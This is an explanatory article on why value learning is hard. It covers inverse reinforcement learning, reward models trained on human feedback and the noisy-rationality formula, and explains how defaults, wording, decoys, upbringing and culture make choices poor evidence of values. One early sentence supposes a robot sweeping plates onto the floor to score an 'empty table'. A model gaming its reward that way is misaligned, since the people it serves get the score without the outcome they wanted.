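# Why human choices are hard to specify for AI value learning: surroundings, experience, culture and the limits of formal models

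## What it means to learn values from choices

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from evidence, mainly their choices, and then acts on what it has inferred. Value learning is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) starts from the difficulty that a machine does what it is programmed to do, which may not match what its programmers intended. If the machine could learn what to value, the programmers would not have to get the whole goal right in advance.

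A system that learns values from choices needs a record of choices and a formal model of how values lead to them. Records are plentiful, but the model is hard to specify because people's choices also depend on their surroundings, experience and culture, which the standard model does not account for.

### Why infer goals instead of writing them down

Soares considers a machine far more capable than any human, tasked with curing cancer by finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body. A count of cancerous cells is easy to program, but it doesn't cover how the machine is allowed to obtain money, laboratories and test subjects. If a designer adds a rule for each of these, those rules will have gaps too.

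Everyday tasks pose the same problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The goal has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write that function. With a simpler function, the robot often scores well without doing what people want. For example, a robot that earns points for an empty table can sweep the plates onto the floor.

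*What is ambitious value learning?* treats specifying what an AI system should do as a problem of definition, separate from engineering. Even a designer with infinite computing power would have to define the behaviour she wanted. Value learning proposes one definition, which is that the system should do whatever serves the values that people's behaviour reveals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a similar proposal, for machines that aim to realise human preferences and learn those preferences from human behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) takes Russell's proposal as a starting point.

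Companies now make a practical version of this argument. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its public description of how its models should behave. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values because their instructions will not cover every situation.

### Environment, policy and reward function

The formal vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. An environment consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the rule by which actions change states. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each state, or for the probability of each action. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how much the person values it.

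In chess, the states are board positions, the actions are legal moves, and the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Given that reward function, a program can learn a strong policy by playing against itself. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use chess as the case where the reward is known, but the reward is not known for most things people want from a machine.

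"Environment" has a much narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because it includes only what the designer wrote into the model. If the designer of a canteen model lists two dishes and a lunch hour, the environment has no counter, queue or colleagues at the next table.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is best, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. A typical method takes a candidate reward function, computes what a person with those values would do in the environment, compares the result with the observed behaviour, and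 adjusts the candidate until the two match as closely as possible.

Learning a reward function should let a program handle new situations, whereas copying what people do works only while the situation stays the same. For example, a program with an estimate of what a driver cares about can plan a route through streets the driver has never used. The largest published application of this approach that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a model with 360 million adjustable numbers to 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model's recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

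For some tasks, there is no human behaviour from which to infer what people want. People cannot show a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body how to move, but they can tell good movement from bad. Christiano and colleagues therefore had a person watch two clips of a program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and mark the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the clips that people preferred. The program then practised to raise its predicted score, and its new behaviour supplied new clips to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

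Developers of language models adopted the same procedure, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collect people's judgments of the model's outputs, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to score well on the reward model. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), the question is how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply apologises and offers an explanation, while the other advises the student to say they were busy and professors have to deal with it. A labeller picks the polite reply, and the reward model learns a little about politeness from that choice.

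Zeng and colleagues point out that the label is a human choice, as is a reply that a person writes for the model to imitate, and that both fall under the theory economists built to explain how commuters choose between bus and car. Learning from preference comparisons is in this sense a form of value learning, since a formula connects a person's choice to the reward function behind it. Unlike a driver, who chooses for herself in the course of her day, a labeller chooses on request between things a machine has done.

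AI developers no longer rely only on human comparisons to align models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that these comparisons made up the vast majority of alignment training for Claude 4 models, and that the company has since added documents that set out principles, along with example answers that explain their reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, covers newer variants in which another AI model supplies the judgments or the reward comes from results that a program can check. It still describes human feedback as a central framework for aligning language models.

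### The noisy-rationality formula

A reward function by itself predicts that a person in the same situation will always do the same thing. People don't. The usual repair is to assume that they mostly choose what they value more and err at random, less often when the difference is large. This is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose equation has the same form:

P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

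Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, R(a) is the value she places on it, and exp is the exponential function, which turns any number into a positive one. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of each option is its right-hand side divided by the total for all options, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably the person chooses what she values more. When β is zero, she chooses completely at random, and as β grows without limit, the formula approaches someone who always takes the best option (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the formula the default model of such choice in reinforcement learning.

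Take a woman named Ana, whose canteen serves a vegetable dish and a meat dish every day. Over 100 days she takes the vegetable dish 60 times. A learner that uses the formula with β = 1 reasons as follows. The ratio of the two probabilities equals exp(R(vegetable) − R(meat)). The observed ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

R(vegetable) − R(meat) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

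So the learner concludes that Ana values the vegetable dish 0.41 more than the meat dish. Rawat and Rust derive the same step for choices that unfold over time. In that case, the logarithm of the ratio gives the difference in total value, including future consequences.

The 0.41 is only a difference, so adding 10 to the value of both dishes would leave Ana's predicted lunches the same. Its size depends on β, since with β = 2 the same 60 days would give 0.20. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback, so somebody has usually chosen the scale beforehand. With only 100 lunches, a conventional 95 per cent interval around the estimate runs from about 0 to 0.8. More lunches would narrow the interval but would not make the number a measure of value, because 0.41 is the 60-to-40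 split written on another scale, and the step from there to what Ana values depends entirely on the formula.

Zeng and colleagues give the standard derivation of the noisy-rationality formula. Each time a person chooses, every option has its fixed value plus a random shock, and the person takes the option with the highest sum. The formula follows exactly if the shocks are independent and all have the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

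Pitis reaches the formula from a different direction, with an argument about how an artificial agent ought to choose. The central assumption is that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose Ana's canteen adds a second vegetable dish, almost identical to the first and worth just as much to her. The odds between the original vegetable dish and the meat dish must stay at 60 to 40, so the formula predicts 37.5 per cent for each vegetable dish and 25 per cent for meat. Her vegetable lunches would rise from 60 to 75 in 100, though the two similar dishes would more plausibly share the original 60. Pitis accepts that the assumption fails for options that resemble each other.

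Practitioners also adjust the formula. Christiano and colleagues did so because it implies that raters stop making mistakes once one clip is far better than the other, whereas real people keep pressing the wrong button at a steady rate. They allowed for a 10 per cent chance that the rater had answered at random. This changes the amount of error in the model, but the error is still random.

### What the formula leaves out

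Ana's choice on a given Tuesday depends on her brain, including her hunger and habits; the counter in front of her; her past, including the dishes her parents cooked and the one that once made her ill; and the customs she grew up with, which shaped her idea of a proper lunch. The formula includes only values and random error, so every other influence on her choice has to be counted as one or the other.

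The learner treats an influence as noise if it pushes Ana towards the vegetable dish on some days and the meat dish on others, and as part of her values if it pushes the same way every day. Write c for the combined strength of all such steady pushes, on the same scale as R. The learner's estimate of R(vegetable) − R(meat) is then actually an estimate of R(vegetable) − R(meat) + c. The same record of 60 and 40 is compatible with different values of c. If c is 0.3, the real difference in value is about 0.11, and without the push Ana would take the vegetable dish on about 53 days in 100. If c is 0.6, she values the meat dish more and the learner has the order backwards.

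The error term covers more than mistakes. In the economists' reading, which Rawat and Rust set out, the random shock stands for things that the chooser knows and the observer does not. Ana may have had vegetables for dinner the night before, for example, and her choice would then look erratic in the data even though it was sensible when she made it.

A designer can reply that the modeled environment is too small and add the counter's layout to the states. The reward function then assigns a value to each dish in each position. If Ana takes more of whatever is nearest the till, the learner will infer that vegetables are worth more to her when they are there. That may be true if she is in a hurry, but she may also have taken what was closest without thinking. The larger model predicts her lunches better but still cannot represent the second possibility, because it has no term for an influence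 that is neither a value nor random.

Training on comparisons has the same gap. Casper and colleagues write the usual model of feedback as a function of the human, the example shown and random noise, and say that it misdescribes the real process in several ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, within a cultural context and often under time pressure. The standard formula has no separate term for any of these conditions.

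This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know how much to cook tomorrow, because 0.41 predicts well at the same counter with the same customers. A value learner will also use the number to order Ana's groceries, or to plan meals for a hospital she has never visited, on the assumption that 0.41 describes something about her that holds in other settings.

Three difficulties follow. First, values are only one of many causes of choices, so a model has to include the other causes and how strongly each one acts. Second, records of choices do not separate these causes. Ana chose all 100 of her lunches at the same counter and after the same childhood, and even a complete account of her behaviour would not determine her values. Third, the learner affects the choices it models. Suppose the canteen lets a system set its menu, and the system, using the estimate of 0.41, cooks more vegetables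 and puts them at the front. Over the next 100 days Ana takes the vegetable dish 70 times, and the system updates its estimate to 0.85, which partly reflects the system's own changes to what the canteen serves and where.

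## How immediate surroundings change a choice

Suppose the canteen staff note each day which dish stands first on the counter. Over Ana's 100 lunches, the vegetable dish stood first on 50 days, and she took it on 40 of them. On the other 50 days it stood last, and she took it on 20. The total is still 60, but the noisy-rationality formula now gives two answers for R(vegetable) − R(meat):

vegetable dish first: ln(40/10) ≈ +1.39

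vegetable dish last: ln(20/30) ≈ −0.41

A learner would conclude that Ana prefers vegetables if it saw only the days with the vegetable dish in front, and that she leans towards meat if it saw only the other days. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap of about 1.8, since its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.9 to 2.7. Something else that varied with the dish's position, such as which cook was on duty, might still explain the gap, and only an experiment could rule that out. But researchers have found similar shifts with defaults, wording, the other options on offer and the chooser's physical state.

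### Defaults

A default is what happens to a person who does nothing. Much of the evidence comes from 401(k) plans, the retirement savings accounts that American employers offer. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large health-care and insurance company that changed its rules on 1 April 1998. Until then, employees had to sign up to save. The company automatically enrolled everyone hired after that date, at 3 per cent of pay, unless they opted out. After 3 to 15 months in the job, 37 per cent of people hired in the year before the change were saving, compared with 86 per cent of those hired in the year after.

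The two groups were otherwise much alike, but the noisy-rationality formula converts these shares into a value for saving over not saving of −0.53 in the earlier group and +1.82 in the later one.

The default also affected people who would have saved anyway. In the later group, 76 per cent of savers contributed exactly 3 per cent of pay, a rate only about a tenth of other savers chose. Madrian and Shea calculate that about 12 per cent of the new employees would have picked a different rate if they had signed up themselves. They suggest two explanations, inertia and a belief that the default was the company's advice. A value learner would need to tell these apart, because an employee who follows advice has a view about which rate is sensible, while one who never got round to filling in the form may have no view at all.

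*For Better or For Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues) found the same pattern at three large firms, where participation under automatic enrolment exceeded 85 per cent. The effect on wealth is much smaller. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared 62,430 employees at nine firms, hired in the year after an automatic savings policy began, with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6 per cent of income. Employees who had to sign up themselves gradually caught up, and people who left a firm cashed out 42 per cent of their balances. So a learner that has data on only an employee's first year will attribute much of the effect of automatic enrolment to her values, an error that data from later years would correct.

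### Wording and the way of asking

Standard theories of choice assume that a preference does not depend on how the options are described or how the question is asked. Neither assumption holds up well. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, even though the probabilities were identical.

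On the way of asking, the psychologist Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes a study that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. They offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

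Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Of the people who had just chosen the safe bet, 87 per cent priced the long shot higher. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding of preference reversals. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments, including that the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals still occurred under their controls.

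Slovic favours the explanation that a question about money draws attention to the amounts of money in the bets. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, preference reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

The effect also appears in choices that don't involve bets. In another experiment that Slovic reviews, 67 per cent of respondents chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other respondents saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would choose the programme that saved more lives. A learner would therefore put lives well ahead of cost if it were trained on the choices, but do nearly the opposite if it were trained on the filled-in numbers. Similarly, a language model's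 reward model could learn different priorities depending on whether labellers compare answers or score them one at a time.

### The other options on offer

The noisy-rationality formula predicts choices poorly when a second, near-identical vegetable dish is added, and it does worse with decoys. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto asked people to choose between two products, each better than the other in one respect, such as quality or price. They then added a third product, the decoy, that was clearly inferior to one of the two but not to the other. Few people chose the decoy, but adding it increased the share of people who chose the product that was clearly better than it.

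A canteen version would be a smaller portion of the vegetable dish at the full price. Suppose nobody takes the small portion, but Ana's vegetable lunches rise from 60 to 68 in 100. With the decoy on the counter, the formula gives

P(vegetable) = exp(R(vegetable)) / [exp(R(vegetable)) + exp(R(meat)) + exp(R(decoy))]

The decoy adds a positive number to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top, so it can only lower the probability of the vegetable dish, whatever value the designer gives the decoy. The learner can fit the new record only by raising the value of the vegetable dish from 0.41 to about 0.75 above the meat dish, although the food has not changed. A possible cause, in line with research that Slovic reviews, is that people look for reasons when they choose, and "bigger than that one for the same money" is an easy reason to find.

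### Hunger and other bodily states

Kanwal and Tran list hunger and arousal among the states that reliably change how impatient people are and how they judge risks. The most famous study of hunger and judgement is much weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after a food break.

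Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who win less often, tended to come up just before the break. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that sensible scheduling could also produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case shortly before lunch will hand down mostly refusals then. The original study therefore cannot show whether, or how much, hunger changes a ruling.

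Hunger also makes Ana's choices at the canteen harder to interpret. If she takes the heavier dish when she has skipped breakfast, food is worth more to her that day, and a good learner should respect that. If she also takes food that she leaves uneaten, the learner should discount the extra food. A record of what she took doesn't distinguish the two cases, and it rarely includes whether she skipped breakfast.

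### Constructed preferences or stable ones

Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a book that shares its title with Slovic's article, conclude from preference reversals that people often construct a preference while they answer the question, using whatever cues are at hand. Slovic uses an old joke about baseball umpires to contrast this with a rival view. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, which illustrates the rival view that people have values much as they have a body temperature, and report them with some error. Another umpire, who says the pitches "ain't nothing till I call them", illustrates the view that people construct their preferences as they answer.

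If people already have values before they choose, the designer of an AI system can study how surroundings distort their choices and correct for the distortion. But if people construct a preference while choosing, there may be no prior value to recover.

The casino results count against the simplest version of the temperature view, in which errors are random, as in the noisy-rationality formula. Random errors should produce reversals in both directions. But the figures imply that only about 11 per cent of people who chose the long shot priced the safe bet higher, while 87 per cent of those who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher. The results could still fit a model in which people have stable values but a systematic bias in pricing. Later work by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed nearly two-thirds of reversals to people pricing the long shot too high relative to their choices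 between that bet and cash. This finding does not establish that the choices reveal people's true preferences and that the prices are mistaken.

Two other findings can each be interpreted in more than one way. Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Perhaps the traders discovered what they had wanted all along, or perhaps the penalties taught them to be consistent. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and then returned to baseline, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They interpret this as people constructing preferences for the decision at hand, but the temperature view would also predict a return to baseline.

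Stable preferences can even explain some of the behaviour around defaults. Choi and colleagues cite a model by Choukhmane in which any change to a savings plan costs the employee $250 in time and trouble, and she keeps her employer's contributions only if she stays in the job long enough. Employees in that model keep the default at first and adjust later, without constructing new preferences.

Each view probably holds for different choices. Slovic makes the claim about construction only for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and gambles. Ana has eaten hundreds of lunches, so her taste in food may be fairly settled. A labeller comparing two answers on a subject new to her is more like the gamblers in Las Vegas.

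### How large the effects are

A nudge changes how options are presented to steer people towards one of them, while leaving the rest available. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. The measure d is the difference between the averages of the nudged group and the other group, divided by the standard deviation, so 0.43 is a little under half of the usual spread between people. Defaults had an average effect of 0.62 in the first version. Mertens and colleagues also estimated that about 15 per cent of nudges would backfire.

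Journals publish successes more readily than failures, which inflates such averages. When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, the average fell to 0.04. They found strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that supply information, but the evidence was inconclusive for nudges that rearrange the options, such as defaults and position on a counter, where the estimate was 0.12 with an interval from 0 to 0.43. A second reanalysis, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), put the overall average at −0.01.

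Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average in both reanalyses hides a wide spread of effects. Refitting the models gives true effects with a standard deviation of 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other. Even with a mean of zero and the smaller standard deviation, about a third of nudges would shift behaviour by more than 0.3 in one direction or the other. The near-zero average also depends on assuming that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Since 91 per cent of the observed effects are positive, the models imply that researchers found many negative effects and left them unpublished. The data are equally consistent with most nudges doing almost nothing and a few doing a lot.

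Some of the largest effect sizes are statistical artefacts. A cafeteria study in the collection found that people ate more when given bigger portions, with a d of 3.08. Many customers ate everything they were served, which reduced the variation in how much they ate. This inflated d, because d is the difference between group averages divided by that variation. For calories over the whole meal, Replication Index puts the effect at about 0.80.

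The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that nudges had smaller effects in trials run by two government nudge units than in trials published in academic journals. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that nudges raised the behaviour in question by 8.7 percentage points on average in the academic trials and by 1.4 in the government trials. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) argues that the 8.7 figure combines results that are not comparable and includes studies that do not test nudging properly.

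Newer syntheses have not settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes one by Hu and colleagues (2025) that covers 14 earlier meta-analyses and 1,638 studies. The average effect was 0.27, but it fell to 0.004 after a correction for small studies, which may overcorrect. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) pooled 89 studies of messages that tell people what others do about their health. The average effect was small and disappeared after adjustment for publication bias.

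The average effect is less useful to a value learner than to a government, because the learner's designer needs to know how much this counter influences this customer. If every nudge had an effect of 0.43, she could subtract a standard correction from each estimate, but the published effects vary widely and some are negative. The research blog Data Colada examines a few of the studies behind the 0.43 and argues that averages of this kind are meaningless. Correcting Ana's record by the average for food nudges could easily make the estimate worse.

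### Letting the reward depend on context

The obvious repair, a separate value for each dish in each position, predicts Ana's lunches well: 80 per cent vegetables when that dish is first and 40 per cent when it is last. But a system that plans her meals in a hospital, where the food arrives on a tray, needs to know what she values when neither dish is first. Write v for that difference in value, and c, as before, for the steady push, which here comes from position:

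v + c(first) = 1.39

v + c(last) = −0.41

These are two equations with three unknowns. Subtracting one from the other shows that the two pushes differ by about 1.8, but v could still be any number. If the designer assumes that the pushes are equal and opposite, v is 0.49 and Ana prefers vegetables. If the designer assumes instead that people grab whatever comes first and choose deliberately only when they have to walk past it, only the days with the vegetable dish last show Ana's preference, so v is −0.41 and she prefers meat. Or the dish at the far end may be hard to see from the queue, in which case v is 1.39. Another thousand lunches at the same counter would make both equations more precise, but the designer would still have to choose among these assumptions.

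The repair also needs a lot of data, because every yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations. Five features (position, hunger, a default side dish, the wording of the menu and the presence of a decoy) produce 32 situations, so 100 lunches give about three for each. If Ana takes the vegetable dish all three times in one situation, the ratio is 3 to 0 and the formula returns an infinite value. A designer can avoid this by assuming that the effects add up, which cuts the 32 estimates to six. But the model then rules out position mattering more when Ana is hungry, and with three lunches per situation the designer has little chance of finding out whether it does.

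## How upbringing and experience form preferences

A model with a term for every feature of the counter still treats Ana's taste, v, as a fixed number. But two customers at the same counter on the same day choose differently, partly because they grew up differently, and a customer's taste can change over the years. A learner that pools ten years of one customer's lunches may be averaging several tastes.

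It is hard to show that upbringing causes such differences. Generous parents tend to have generous children, but the children may have copied their parents, inherited their genes, or grown up with more to give away. Researchers address this problem by assigning an experience at random, or by finding an event that gave otherwise similar people different experiences.

### A year with a mentor

For *The Formation of Prosociality* (2018), Kosse, Deckers and colleagues recruited 590 families in Bonn and Cologne who had a child in primary school and who had a low income, little parental education or a single parent. They randomly chose 212 families and offered each child a volunteer mentor for up to a year. The other 378 families were the control group. The mentors, mostly university students, spent about an afternoon a week with the child, cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking. The children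 who took part met their mentor 23 times on average, for about 92 hours in total.

The outcome was prosociality, which covers helping and trusting other people. Children divided tokens, which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and a child they did not know. They also said how much they trusted other people, and their mothers rated how considerate they were. After the programme, children offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group on the three measures combined, enough to close the gap between poorer and better-off children in the study. Two years after the mentoring ended, the difference was still 0.22. About a quarter of the children offered a mentor never got one, and the estimated effect on those who did is about 0.40.

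The results of the sharing game changed significantly, though the mothers' ratings on their own did not. The game is the measure closest to what a value learner would use, because the children gave up real toys.

The mentors were much more prosocial than the mothers, but about equally patient and willing to take risks. The children's patience and risk-taking did not change, which fits the idea that children take on the traits of a role model. Kosse and colleagues attribute about 40 per cent of the effect to the mentors' prosociality and another 20 per cent to more time in close interaction. This breakdown is less certain than the overall effect, because the study did not randomise how prosocial each child's mentor was. CrimeSolutions' *Baloo and You (Germany)* describes a further follow-up of 479 of the children at the end of 2018, but this one concerned their schooling.

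### Lessons in patience

Alan and Ertac (2017), in *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, tested whether teachers could make children more patient. They randomly assigned 37 state primary schools in Istanbul, so that teachers in 25 gave eight weeks of lessons on imagining the future and pupils in the other 12 never had the lessons. In one story from the lessons, a girl who wants a bicycle uses a time machine to visit two futures, one where she saved for it and one where she didn't.

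The researchers then offered the children real gifts. In the first test, each child chose between two gifts today and a larger number in a week. Children who had taken the lessons were willing to wait for 0.82 fewer gifts on average, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. In a later test, each child split five tokens between today and next week, and any tokens left for next week grew by a quarter. The control group put an average of 2.02 tokens on today, and the children who had taken the lessons put 0.46 fewer. The effect was no smaller when the children chose anonymously.

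Almost three years after the first lessons, Alan and Ertac traced 63 per cent of the pupils to their middle schools. The effect was then 0.16 to 0.23 standard deviations for choices with a two-week wait. It had lasted mainly among pupils who were already doing well at school.

Alan and Ertac do not claim that the lessons changed how much the children valued the future. The children may instead have come to see themselves as patient and enjoyed acting that way. Both explanations predict the same choices in the gift test, but the difference matters for a system that acts on what it infers. If the system saves automatically on a pupil's behalf, a pupil who cares more about the future gets what she wants, but one who enjoys holding out loses that enjoyment, even though she gets a larger sum.

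Other programmes have had smaller effects. Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch (2023), in *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?*, pooled eleven randomised trials and found an average gain in patience of 0.05 standard deviations, which is compatible with no effect. For primary-school children the gain was about 0.18. Effects appeared to fade by about 20 months, so the Istanbul result is unusually durable. In their own trial in Uganda, with 1,217 people aged 16 to 82, a day of financial training made young people, but not adults, more patient 15 months later.

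Apparent effects of age might instead have come from differences between programmes. To separate the two, Breitkopf, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *The Right Timing Matters*, gave the same 28-week course to four school grades in Bangladesh and measured self-control, patience and prosociality in about 3,200 children. Self-control rose by 0.20 standard deviations in grade 2, where children are seven or eight, and by less than 0.05 in grades 4 and 5. The effect on patience was also largest in grade 2, though across all grades it was too small to distinguish from zero. The course changed prosociality about as much at eleven as at seven.

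### Four decades under a different state

The division of Germany came close to randomly assigning people to a political system, because the Allies' bargaining and the position of their armies in 1945 fixed the border. East Germans then lived under a communist government until 1990. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used a household survey from 1997 and 2002, with about 7,000 responses from East Germans and 11,400 from West Germans. Respondents said whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for families, people who need care, and people who are unemployed, ill or old.

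East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after adjusting for income, employment and education. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. The overall difference shrank between the two surveys, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at that rate it would almost vanish in 20 to 40 years. They attributed two-thirds of the change to people revising their views and the rest to younger generations replacing older ones.

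The convergence has not continued at that rate. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to favour the state, depending on the question. The gap narrowed by 4 to 7 points by 2002, but over the next 15 years it hardly changed except on the question about unemployment. Individuals' views had, on average, stopped converging. Among people born after reunification, those with East German parents still lean more towards the state, so families seem to pass the preference on.

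Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) object in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* that the two populations were never comparable. Data from before the Second World War already show social and economic differences along the later border, the war and the occupying forces affected the two sides differently, and a fifth of the East's population, far from a random sample, fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had anticipated the point about migration, arguing that if the gap existed only because people who disliked state intervention had left, those who stayed should have kept their views after 1990, and at first they did not. This is a good argument that communism had some effect, but a weaker guide to the size of that effect, because older differences or selective migration would also produce the part of the gap that has persisted since 2002.

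Different beliefs may also explain part of the gap. East Germans were more likely to think that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out, and someone who thinks so has a reason to want a stronger state even if she has the same values as a West German.

### A formula for lifetime experience

To use a person's history, a learner has to put it into a form that fits in a model. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel did this for the stock market in *Depression Babies* (2011). They reduced each person's history to one number, a weighted average of the market's yearly returns since her birth. Write r(k) for the return k years ago. Its weight is

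w(k) = (age − k)^λ / [(age − 1)^λ + (age − 2)^λ + … + 1^λ]

and her experienced return is

A = w(1)r(1) + w(2)r(2) + … + w(age − 1)r(age − 1).

The bottom of the fraction makes the weights add up to 1. The parameter λ sets how fast memory fades. If λ is 0, every year of her life counts equally. If it is positive, recent years count more, and if it is negative, early childhood counts most. Malmendier and Nagel estimated λ rather than choosing it in advance. They looked for the value that best explained the financial decisions of American households between 1960 and 2007, and most of their estimates fell between 1 and 2.

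Suppose Ana is 30 and her mother is 60, and the market has returned 8 per cent in every year except the last five, when it lost 10 per cent a year. With λ = 1, Ana's weights are proportional to 29, 28, 27 and so on down to 1, which add up to 435. The five bad years have 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 + 25 = 135 of that, or 31 per cent. Her experienced return is therefore

0.31 × (−10) + 0.69 × 8 ≈ 2.4 per cent.

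Her mother's weights run from 59 down to 1 and add up to 1,770. The bad years account for 285 of that, or 16 per cent, and her experienced return is about 5.1 per cent. The same crash has affected the younger woman more because she has fewer good years to offset it.

| λ | Ana, aged 30 | Her mother, aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 3.8% |

Malmendier and Nagel then found that people with a higher experienced return were more likely to own shares and put more of their savings into them. They compared people of different ages in the same year and tracked how the differences between generations changed over time. This removes the effects of anything that affects everyone in a given year and anything typical of a particular age.

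A higher A was also associated with more optimistic forecasts of future returns, so experience may change what people expect rather than how much risk they like. If Ana avoids shares because she expects another crash, a financial adviser can show her a longer run of data. If she dislikes the risk itself, the adviser should leave her savings where they are.

The formula requires only one extra parameter, far fewer than the 32 situations at the counter. It works because stock returns are on public record and everyone of the same age lived through the same ones, but nobody has a record of what Ana's parents cooked.

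### What twin studies measure

Children also differ from birth, and twin studies estimate how much of the variation between people goes with genetic differences. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, the simplest method attributes the excess to genes and doubles it, since the two kinds of twins differ by half the genetic variation:

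heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If the correlation for a trait is 0.3 between identical twins and 0.2 between fraternal twins, for example, its estimated heritability is twice the difference, or 0.2. Twin studies that use this method assume that identical twins do not have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins. David Cesarini and colleagues (2009) gave Swedish twins choices about risky gambles and about giving money away, and estimated that genetic differences account for about 20 per cent of the variation in each.

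Heritability describes differences within a population, so it can't divide one person's choice about risk into, say, 20 per cent brain and 80 per cent surroundings. If all the customers in a canteen had the same upbringing and face the same counter, any differences in what they eat must come from their genes, apart from chance, so heritability is high. Moving the vegetable dish to the front could still change what everybody eats. If customers from very different homes joined the queue, heritability would probably fall, even though the original customers' brains had not changed.

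Genes and surroundings do not act separately. A child who is sociable from birth attracts more company, and the twin method counts the effects of that company as genetic. The remaining 80 per cent includes chance and measurement error as well as upbringing. Upbringing also acts through the brain, so a mentor's example can affect how a child shares her toys a year later only if it has left some trace there.

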